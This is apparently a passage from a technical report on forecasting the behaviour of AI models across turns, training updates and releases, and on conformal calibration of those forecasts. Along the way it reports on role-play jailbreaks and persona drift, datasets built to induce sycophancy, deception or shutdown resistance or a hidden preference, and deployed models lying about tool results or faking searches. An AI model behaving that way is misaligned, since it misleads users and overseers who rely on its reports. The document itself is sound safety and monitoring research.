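A forecaster can exploit the design of a study even when the training and test data are split correctly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations, to judge at each turn whether the user had provided enough information for an answer. No conversation appeared in both the training and test data, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.935. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a rule based only on how far the conversation had progressed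 scored 0.934, because users in the study tended to supply the missing information late. Among turns with the same number, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did about as well on average. A forecaster for learning systems should likewise have to beat a rule that uses only the session number, as well as the no-change forecast.

### Forecasting the next turn

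The shortest useful horizon is a single turn, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a model's character at that horizon in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role, and did the same for its default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model is acting as its usual assistant and falls as it takes on another character.

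Lu and colleagues then tracked this number through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The models stayed in their normal range when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three models, whichever of the three frontier models played the user.

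To find out what moved the models, the researchers converted each of 15,000 user messages into a vector representing its meaning, then used the vector to predict the position of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end. Messages in which users pressed a model about its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice moved it away from that end.

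Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. The percentages of variance that messages explain in position and in change don't settle this. Suppose those figures are 65% for position and 10% for change, and that the overall spread of positions stays constant. If the remaining 35% of the variance in position is new noise at every turn, a forecast that the position won't change would do worse than always guessing the average. If it is a fixed offset for each conversation, the no-change forecast would explain about 74% of the variance, more than the message does. Comparing the no-change forecast directly with one based on the message would show which case is closer to the truth.

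The forecast also requires a message the user has already sent. There is still time to change the reply, but forecasting later turns would require predicting the user's next messages. The user can also reverse the drift. In one conversation, Qwen had adopted the role of a dealer in inside information and was answering unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

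A model's position on the axis is only a rough guide to its behaviour. In a separate experiment, models answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The position of the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, explaining 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Position was more informative at the assistant end, where models very rarely gave harmful answers.

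To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping. If $h$ is the activation vector at some layer, $v$ the axis (scaled to length one) and $\tau$ a minimum position, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

If the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ falls below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back to $\tau$, and otherwise it changes nothing. Capping a band of 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same measures, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Capping acts on every word and needs no forecast, so nobody has to decide when to send a corrective prompt.

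These results cover drift within one session, in models much weaker than today's best, with simulated users. They don't show whether a drifted model's notes carry the drift into the next session.

### Learning from reruns

A transcript may contain information about a model's future behaviour that isn't obvious from reading it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained models called Behavior Forecasters to extract this information from the transcripts of a reasoning model, which reasons at length in writing before it answers. One forecaster receives the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run, and predicts how often the reasoning model would give the same answer if it ran again. A second forecaster predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

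The labels come from running the target model repeatedly, without human judgment. The researchers ran the model 10 times on each prompt. If 7 runs gave the same answer, the label for each of those runs is 6/9, the share of the other runs that agree with it. For the second task, they deleted one part of the prompt, ran the model another 10 times and measured the proportional fall in the frequency of the original answer. A fall from 9 runs in 10 to 3 in 10 gives a label of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

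Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target model with a small prediction layer added, and training adjusts all its weights. For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasts of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true frequencies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same text, reached 0.22 and 0.27. On the second task, the trained forecaster scored 0.65, against 0.42 and 0.52 for the larger models. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute.

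Tests on a second target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show where the advantage comes from. For repeated answers, the correlation was 0.57 with the full method, 0.48 when the forecaster had the same architecture but started from random weights, and 0.32 without the reasoning text. For the second task, the reasoning text hardly mattered: in the closest comparison, removing it lowered the score from 0.723 to 0.714, although Levy and colleagues write that removing it hurts both tasks substantially. Starting from the target's weights mattered much more on that task, since a forecaster that started from random weights scored only 0.53.

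The forecasters transferred poorly to new material. When the researchers held out one of their three datasets, the correlation for repeated answers was between 0.005 and 0.24. Training on that dataset for up to about 600 steps raised it to between 0.19 and 0.54. A provider would therefore need fresh labels whenever customers began to use the system for something new.

As with the persona formula, the reported correlations do not measure calibration. The target is also frozen, so "future behaviour" here means more samples from the same distribution.

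The method for making labels could be extended to learning systems, but it would take much more computation. The tester would copy an instance, run each copy through the next 20 sessions and record how many cross the line, instead of rerunning one prompt. The repeated-answer task used 4,500 prompts with 10 runs each. The same number of starting states and runs, with 20 sessions per run and a 200-prompt test at the end, would require 900,000 sessions and 9 million test prompts. Using more starting states and fewer copies of each would reduce the computation, since a forecaster can be trained with a proper scoring rule on single outcomes. He and Jiralerspong found something similar in their own data, where new prompts helped more than extra answers to old ones.

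### Forecasting an update before it happens

When a system learns in batches, a forecaster can read the data for an update before the update happens. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench to test how well forecasters can predict an update's effects from its data. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure mode more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception and resistance to shutdown.

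Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field, such as an assistant that flatters people with bad business plans. A model wrote the examples, and the researchers removed any that a second model, acting as a safety monitor, flagged. Six datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 are real training collections with up to half their examples replaced by bad ones.

To get the true answers, Chen and colleagues trained the models and tested them before and after. Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and the model answers each question 20 times. A failure "emerges" if the model picks the misaligned option more often after training, and the rise is both statistically significant and larger than that model's usual change after training on harmless data. The second condition is needed because, with this many questions, a rise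 of half a percentage point can be significant.

The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, none of which appear in the forecasters' training data. The failure emerged in 95 of its 426 cases. Frontier models given 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the target and the rules scored AUROCs of 0.48–0.65. The target models scored lower, at 0.448, when forecasting their own changes. Three frontier models improved from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, but this only works if someone has already trained those weaker models.

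The best forecaster combined four signals:

- $\alpha$, how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases;
- $\gamma$, a rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure mode;
- $B$, the dataset's highest such rating for any failure mode;
- $b$, how often the target already picks the misaligned option.

To produce the ratings, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report, which Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores. A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability $p$. With every signal measured in standard deviations from its mean, the fitted formula is

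$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b.$$

The forecast is 12% for a case that is average in every respect and 48% if the dataset is one standard deviation worse on both ratings. $B$ is the maximum of the $\gamma$ scores, and the two have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can barely separate their effects. The negative weight on $\gamma$ therefore doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer, and dropping $\gamma$ leaves the results essentially unchanged.

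### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Since 22% of the test cases emerged, a forecaster that gave every case a 22% probability would get a Brier score of about 0.173. The table compares the other forecasters with this one.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill against the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0% |
| Inkling, an open-weight model, prompted | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |
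| Inkling, trained on the outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Failure mode's base rate only | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the same four signals as the regression and ranked the cases almost as well. But its probabilities were worse than no forecast at all, as the overconfident forecaster's were in the online-shop example.

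GPT-5.6 Sol's problem may have come partly from how the event was defined. The prompt stated that a rise must exceed the model's usual movement but didn't give the threshold, while the regression had learned from outcomes that already reflected it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference but didn't test how much it mattered. Either way, the problem is probably easy to fix. A language model's stated probabilities can be recalibrated using past outcomes, like those of any other forecaster, and the regression's performance levelled off after about 1,000 training cases. Anyone who uses a language model's forecasts should recalibrate them before trusting them, even if the model's AUROC is high.

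The base rate of each failure mode is harder to beat than the constant. The regression's skill is 23% relative to the constant but only 12% relative to the base rates, which score 0.153. The base rates also have a higher AUROC than every prompted frontier model. But they can't distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one, because they give the same forecast for a given failure mode whatever the dataset. Reading the data helps with this, raising the AUROC within a single failure mode from 0.70 without the dataset ratings to 0.80 with them.

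The 426 cases are also not fully independent, since they come from only 27 trained models. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The small gap in ranking between GPT-5.6 Sol and the regression could easily be due to chance, but the gap in their Brier scores is much larger.

The benchmark also illustrates why the split matters. On new datasets but familiar models, more flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, against 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger, unfamiliar models, the flexible methods scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the regression scored 0.79. A developer who had tested only on existing versions would have picked the worse forecaster for the next one.

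The forecasts may not predict behaviour outside a multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspicious rows from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, and trained models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models were less misaligned than when trained on the full data, though for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of rows at random worked better. In 1,500 simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, filtering made no clear difference.

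### Predicting updates from activations

A developer with access to the model's internals can skip the ratings and try to imitate the update. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the training examples through the model before it is trained on them, average the activations at the last word of each example, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the examples carry a hidden tendency, the answers should shift in the same direction as they would after training.

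They tested the idea on data that induces a preference for something without mentioning it. Human and automated checks had removed any visible connection to that thing, but training on the data could still change how often Qwen3-14B named it as a favourite.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
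| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method gets the direction right in three cases and the size roughly right in two. It misses most of a very large change for Reagan, and it predicts a rise for New York when the actual value fell sharply. Its average error is 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for the no-change forecast. In four tests of unsafe answers, where the changes were small, the corresponding errors were 4.0 and 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of multipliers. If "best" means closest to what training later produced, a real forecaster would do worse, because it has to choose the multiplier in advance.

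The method took about a fifth of the GPU time of training Qwen3-14B, and it picked up a signal that keyword searches and a language model reading the data missed, so it is a plausible way to choose which datasets to test in a trial run. It currently gives a single number without a probability, so nobody can check its calibration. Developers could in principle add the size of the response as a fifth signal in a regression like that of Chen and colleagues, but only for models whose activations they can read.

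Both methods assume that the update imitates its training examples. Many learning systems will instead learn from feedback, as Cursor's do from accepted and rejected suggestions. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work with this sort of data. They use features extracted from a model's activations to find the concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and list them before training begins. Their reasoning is that a reward changes the model's probabilities according to

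$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a constant that limits how far the model moves. Any concept that tends to come with a higher reward therefore becomes more likely, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. By this route they found that Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak. The result of the analysis is a list of hypotheses rather than a set of probabilities, but a forecaster for CodeBot could start from such a list. It might show, for instance, that accepted suggestions contain fewer refusals.

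### From one update to a hundred

All of this evidence concerns a single update to a model that the developer has just tested. A deployed system might have a hundred updates in a month, and a forecaster that predicts the effects of one update well can still be useless for predicting the effects of the whole series.

Small changes can add up without affecting the correct answer to the question in AlignmentForecastBench. Suppose each update raises harmful compliance by 0.4 points, which is below the threshold for a change that counts. The correct answer is "no" for each of a hundred such updates, even though together they raise the compliance rate by 40 points.

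Forecasting the size of each change avoids that trap but introduces another. To forecast the second update, the forecaster has to start from its own forecast of the first. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the forecast and the truth after $n$ updates, $\varepsilon_n$ the new error made at each step, and $a$ the share of an existing error that carries over. Then

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + \varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose the new errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. If $a = 0.9$, perhaps because users complain when the assistant misbehaves and it corrects itself, the typical error levels off at about 2.3 points. If $a = 1$, it reaches 10 points after a hundred updates. If $a = 1.05$, because each lapse makes the next more likely, the formula gives over 400 points after the same number of updates. A percentage can't be off by that much, so the forecast contains no information. Consistent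 errors are worse than random ones. A bias of 0.2 points per update is almost impossible to detect in one step, but with $a = 1$ it adds up to 20 points after a hundred updates.

Small errors in the probabilities of rare events also grow over many updates. If the true risk per update is 2% and the forecaster predicts 1%, the error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score for one update. Over a hundred independent updates, the forecast implies a 63% chance that the event happens at least once, when the true chance is 87%.

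The current forecasters are also poorly suited to repeated use because they hardly take the model into account. Three of the four signals Chen and colleagues use are the same for every target model, and they describe their forecaster as mostly a rating of how hazardous a dataset is. If similar data arrived every day, the forecaster would give nearly the same probability on day 100 as on day 1, whatever the model had learned in between. Yet the dataset accounted for only 33% of the variation in their training outcomes, while the particular combination of model and dataset accounted for 40%. Some of that 40% is noise in the labels, but the rest suggests that the same data can affect a model differently once it has changed.

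The data for later updates doesn't exist yet either, because the fiftieth batch will depend on how users respond to the model that the first 49 updates produced.

To avoid accumulating errors, a developer can train the forecaster directly on the long horizon, using rows that pair the current state with the profile measured 100 updates later. The forecaster then never builds on its own forecasts. But a trajectory of 100 updates provides only one such row, compared with 100 rows for the one-step problem. By the earlier calculation, telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes about 980 independent cases, which here means 98,000 updates. Wang and colleagues needed between 28 and 42 minutes on one GPU to train their 14-billion-parameter model once. At that rate, the updates would take about 57,000 GPU-hours, not counting the time needed to measure the profiles. A large developer could afford this for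 a model of that size, but most of its customers could not.

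## Keeping forecasts calibrated after release

Researchers tested most of the forecasts described so far against recorded data, simulated users or test questions. The best test against real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release.

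Deployment simulation starts from real conversations with the model already in service. The researchers pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool results. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur. The same grader later labels real traffic to measure the actual rate. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

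Starting from real conversations also makes tests harder for the model to distinguish from real traffic. When asked to make this distinction, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

### How good the forecasts were

Thirteen of the rates for disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%). Comparing models on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave correctly predicted 7 (54%). Three of this second method's six errors occurred because no model produced extremist content on its prompts, so it predicted no change.

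Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because rates range from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000 replies and common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, which uses the previous model's rates.

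The researchers had preregistered a comparison of the simulation with the no-change forecast on the logarithmic score. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and looking only at those that did will always make the no-change forecast look bad.

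| GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | No-change forecast | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, would almost disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

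Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, then finalized their forecasts for the model before looking at the outcomes. The result is therefore a blind test, but not strictly a prediction made before release.

### Unfaithful tests and changed users

A simulated rate can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the simulated rates on the previous model's openings and on GPT-5.4's own, then

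$$\ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{\text{actual}} = \ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} + \ln\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{\text{actual}}.$$

The first term on the right is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. They can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software, since fixed, that sampled replies differently from the live product. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a reply may depend on files or web pages that have changed. In a separate trial on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model given a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the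 real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

A forecast for a frozen system can also go out of date because its users change. When the researchers used conversation openings from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. In the typical category, rates varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

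Deployment simulation forecasts the behavior of a succession of frozen models, not of one model as it learns. It also replaces only one reply, so it leaves out how the user and the model adapt to each other afterwards. For a learning system, the method is more useful for measurement than for forecasting. A provider could replay the openings of recent conversations on a copy of an instance, with its memory in place, to measure how it currently behaves on realistic inputs. Forecasting would still require a way to estimate the instance's future state.

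Outcomes from one release can also correct the forecasts for the next. The simulation estimated a harassment rate of 37.6 for the old model, GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the actual 63.4. Across the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures, this correction would have reduced the average error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39, compared with 1.65 for a forecast of no change. Nine categories examined after the fact are weak evidence, and the correction assumes that the test environment distorts both models equally. It is also made only once per release, while a learning system needs continual correction.

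### Widening after a miss and narrowing after a hit

Conformal prediction uses any forecaster's past errors to set the width of an interval around its next forecast. A 90% interval is wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. This works if the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A learning system breaks that assumption, since errors from its first month may be of little use in predicting errors in its sixth.

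Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does without the assumption. It widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\eta$ the step size and $a_t$ the share of past errors that the interval at step $t$ leaves out. Then

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

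where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a team forecasts the harmful-compliance rate of the online shop's assistant one session ahead, with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.02$. The first interval is wide enough to cover 90% of past errors. A miss lowers $a$ by 0.018, to 0.082, so the next interval is wide enough to cover 91.8%. A hit raises $a$ by 0.002. Nine hits undo one miss, so misses settle at one in ten. Six misses in a row would take $a$ below zero, and the next interval would then cover the whole range from 0% to 100%, so it could not miss.

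If $a$ rises above 1, the interval is empty and has to miss. These two extremes keep $a$ between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up all the updates over $T$ steps gives $a_{T+1} = a_1 + \eta\sum_t(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$, and therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|a_1 - a_{T+1}|}{\eta T} \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is $46/T$, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 0.09 of the target after 500 steps and within about 0.009 after 5,000, however the system behaves.

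The guarantee is tighter for safety, which depends on limiting excess misses, because the 0.09 applies when intervals are too wide and miss too rarely. Misses are most frequent when $a$ ends at $-\eta$. The miss rate then exceeds the target by at most $(0.10 + 0.02)/(0.02 \times 500)$, or 0.012, so at most 56 of the first 500 forecasts can miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. They present results for four of 12 shares, chosen because ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed on them. The ordinary intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Averaged over two years of trading, the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed about as close to 90% as random variation allows.

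### What long-run coverage leaves open

The guarantee applies to calibration but not to sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. A forecaster can get 90% coverage without any data by giving the whole range of possible values for nine of every ten forecasts and an empty interval for the tenth.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) discusses the criticism that the original method for adaptive intervals may reach its coverage target by swinging between intervals that are too wide and too narrow. A larger step size makes the method react faster but swing more. The paper's revised method runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently.

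The guarantee makes some swinging unavoidable. If a perfect forecaster issued 500 correct 90% intervals, it would have more than 56 misses about one time in six, by chance. A method that never allows more than 56 must sometimes widen intervals that were already right. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when such a guarantee makes a method perform worse on stable data. Suppose a method guarantees that the average miss rate over $T$ forecasts stays within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target. For $\beta$ up to one half, a well-designed method can still do about as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction. Above one half, the errors in its step-by-step coverage must add up at the faster rate of $T^\beta$. The constant step size used above corresponds to $\beta = 1$. A step size that shrinks over time gives a smaller $\beta$ and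 steadier intervals, but the method then reacts slowly if the system changes late in its life.

For a safety team, the bigger problem is which forecasts miss. In the online-shop example, 58 of 1,000 instances cross the threshold. Suppose a forecaster's intervals miss all 58 of those outcomes and contain the other 942. Coverage is 94.2%, which is above target, so if all the instances share one value of $a$, the method narrows the intervals.

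*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of hourly share returns, daily sales of shop items and household electricity use. In all three cases, ordinary conformal intervals covered slightly over 90% of outcomes on average, but only 58% to 65% for the worst-covered tenth of shares, items or households. Chance explains only a little of that gap. If every interval were correctly calibrated and the misses were independent, coverage for the worst tenth, picked out afterwards, would still be about 88%.

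No adjustment can remove the problem entirely. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, point out that long-run guarantees do not ensure coverage in a particular situation, over a particular period, or at all horizons together. Without assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed the right coverage in every situation would generally need intervals that are infinitely wide on average. A provider can keep a separate value of $a$ for each group of users chosen in advance, but each value is then based on fewer outcomes.

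### Outcomes that arrive late

A forecast made 20 sessions ahead can't be scored until those sessions have passed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) therefore keeps a separate $a$ and step size for each horizon, and updates each $a$ when the outcomes for its horizon arrive. This also allows a different target at each horizon. In an example on electricity demand, 90% intervals five hours ahead were about three times as wide as those one hour ahead. With a 70% target at five hours, they were less than twice as wide.

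Hallberg Szabadváry's bound has no term for the delay. Later papers add one, and its size depends on how the updates are organised. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a rule in which each outcome adjusts only the interval for 20 steps later. This amounts to running 20 separate sequences, each with a twentieth of the outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests the same approach for delayed observations. With the earlier numbers, the bound becomes $920/T$. At 500 steps this is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, and at 5,000 steps it is still 0.18.

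A single running threshold has a much better guarantee. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a method that adjusts the width of the interval directly, using each outcome as soon as it arrives. If the largest possible error is $B$ and the longest delay $d$, the average miss rate is within

$$\frac{B}{\eta T} + \frac{d+1}{T}$$

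of the target. With errors scaled so that $B = 1$, a delay of 20 and $\eta = 0.02$, this is $71/T$, or 0.014 after 5,000 steps. These are worst-case bounds, so the two methods may differ much less in practice.

Wang and Hyndman's bound also has a small term for delay. Because errors at neighbouring horizons tend to be correlated, their method forecasts the coming error from recent errors and shifts the interval accordingly. For electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, this made the seven-day intervals 22% narrower on average than those from a version that treated each horizon separately. The long-run guarantee holds even if the error forecasts are inaccurate, provided the difference between forecast and actual errors is bounded.

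Forecasts can fail badly over a short period even when the delay term in the long-run bound is small. Suppose an assistant's behaviour changes suddenly in session 100. By the time the forecaster learns of the first miss, it has issued intervals for sessions 100 to 119, and all 20 may be wrong. With 180 hits at other times, average coverage would still meet a 90% target.

Late outcomes are more useful when forecast errors persist for longer. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay $\tau$ by a memory length $L$, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 37% of its starting value. In their simplest model, the correlation left after the delay is $e^{-\tau/L}$. With a delay of 20 sessions, that is 37% if $L$ is 20 sessions and 2% if $L$ is 5. Interval quality tracked the ratio $\tau/L$ closely in simulations of this kind, but less closely when the spread of the errors varied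 or the process switched between regimes. For an AI system, $L$ would have to be estimated from recorded trajectories, and it might differ greatly between one user's long project and another's.

### Profiles that are seldom measured

The long-run bound depends on the number of scored forecasts, and a team that measures its assistant once a week has only 52 after a year. By the earlier calculation, up to 11 of those 52 intervals (21%) could miss without breaking the guarantee. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 0.009 of the target would take 5,000 weeks, and few assistants will keep the same users and tasks for that long.

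A provider with many instances can pool their outcomes, but following all of them may cost too much. Wang and Simeone consider a forecaster that can track only $K$ pending forecasts at once. It chooses at random which to follow and gives more weight to outcomes that it was unlikely to observe. If a forecast had a one in ten chance of follow-up, for instance, its outcome counts ten times. Leaving out constants, the gap from the target then shrinks as

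$$\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{K/(K+1)}.$$

For a delay of 20 and 5,000 forecasts, this is 0.063 if the forecaster can track one at a time, 0.016 if it can track three, and 0.004 if there is no limit. To match the unlimited rate, capacity only needs to grow with the logarithm of $T/d$. Limited testing therefore need not be a large obstacle, as long as the choice of what to track is random.

If a provider doesn't choose at random which cases to measure, it may learn very little about the rest. Tu and Giesecke show that if the provider measures a share $\pi$ of cases and finds a miss rate $m$ among them, the overall miss rate can be anywhere from $\pi m$ to $\pi m + 1 - \pi$. With a fifth of cases measured and a miss rate of 10% among them, the overall rate could be between 2% and 82%. Collecting more data can't narrow this range if the share of cases measured stays the same.

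A provider that mainly tests instances whose users complain gets an unrepresentative sample. It can avoid this by drawing instances at random, although it won't have access to all of them. The OpenAI study, for example, left out temporary chats, business accounts and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Outcomes can also go missing, or change, because someone intervened after seeing the forecast.

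### Borrowing from similar instances

Errors from other instances can help calibrate forecasts for an instance with few outcomes of its own. Tu and Giesecke's method builds each new interval for a target from the latest errors on its peers, giving more weight to peers whose past is similar to the target's. The weight on peer $k$ is proportional to $\exp(-\rho_k^2/2h^2)$, where $\rho_k$ is the distance between the average past features of the peer and those of the target, and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The target also has its own $a$, which changes only when one of its own outcomes arrives.

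When the researchers revealed a fifth of the targets' outcomes, coverage for the worst-covered tenth rose from the earlier 58–65% to about 85%. Similarity weights alone gave 70–77%, and adaptation alone gave 81–84%. The weights helped most when outcomes were scarce. On average, the intervals ranged from 4% narrower to 17% wider than ordinary conformal intervals, so the gain did not come from making every interval much wider.

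A provider could apply this by measuring a random sample of assistants every day and using the forecast errors on that sample to set the prediction intervals for the rest. This should work best for changes that many assistants share. If a central weight update makes every assistant less predictable, the provider will see larger errors in the sample the same day, long before most of the other assistants have a new outcome of their own.

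The method assumes that instances with similar histories have similar errors. Tu and Giesecke bound the chance of a miss by

$$a + \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k,$$

where $a$ is the target's current level, $w_k$ the weight on peer $k$, and $\delta_k$ a number from 0 to 1 for how much the joint distribution of errors would change if peer $k$ and the target swapped places. They prove that the data cannot reveal the size of this sum. Two situations can produce identical records up to the moment of the forecast, even though the interval never misses in one and misses half the time in the other. Differences in stored notes that don't yet affect test results could have this effect. Comparing memories might reveal them, but average features of past work would not.

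Histories also matter within a single task. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate whole runs of an agent instead of final answers, because a fluent answer can rest on a bad search result or a failed tool call. Each step $j$ gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j),$$

which is high if any step looks risky. The system accepts runs below a threshold and stops or refers the others. If past and future runs are exchangeable, the method can set the threshold so that the share of runs that are both accepted and faulty stays below a target. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but an instance that learns from each run breaks the exchangeability between its own runs. Whole histories of separate instances are a safer unit, provided that they don't share a memory and their users come from the same population as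 future users.

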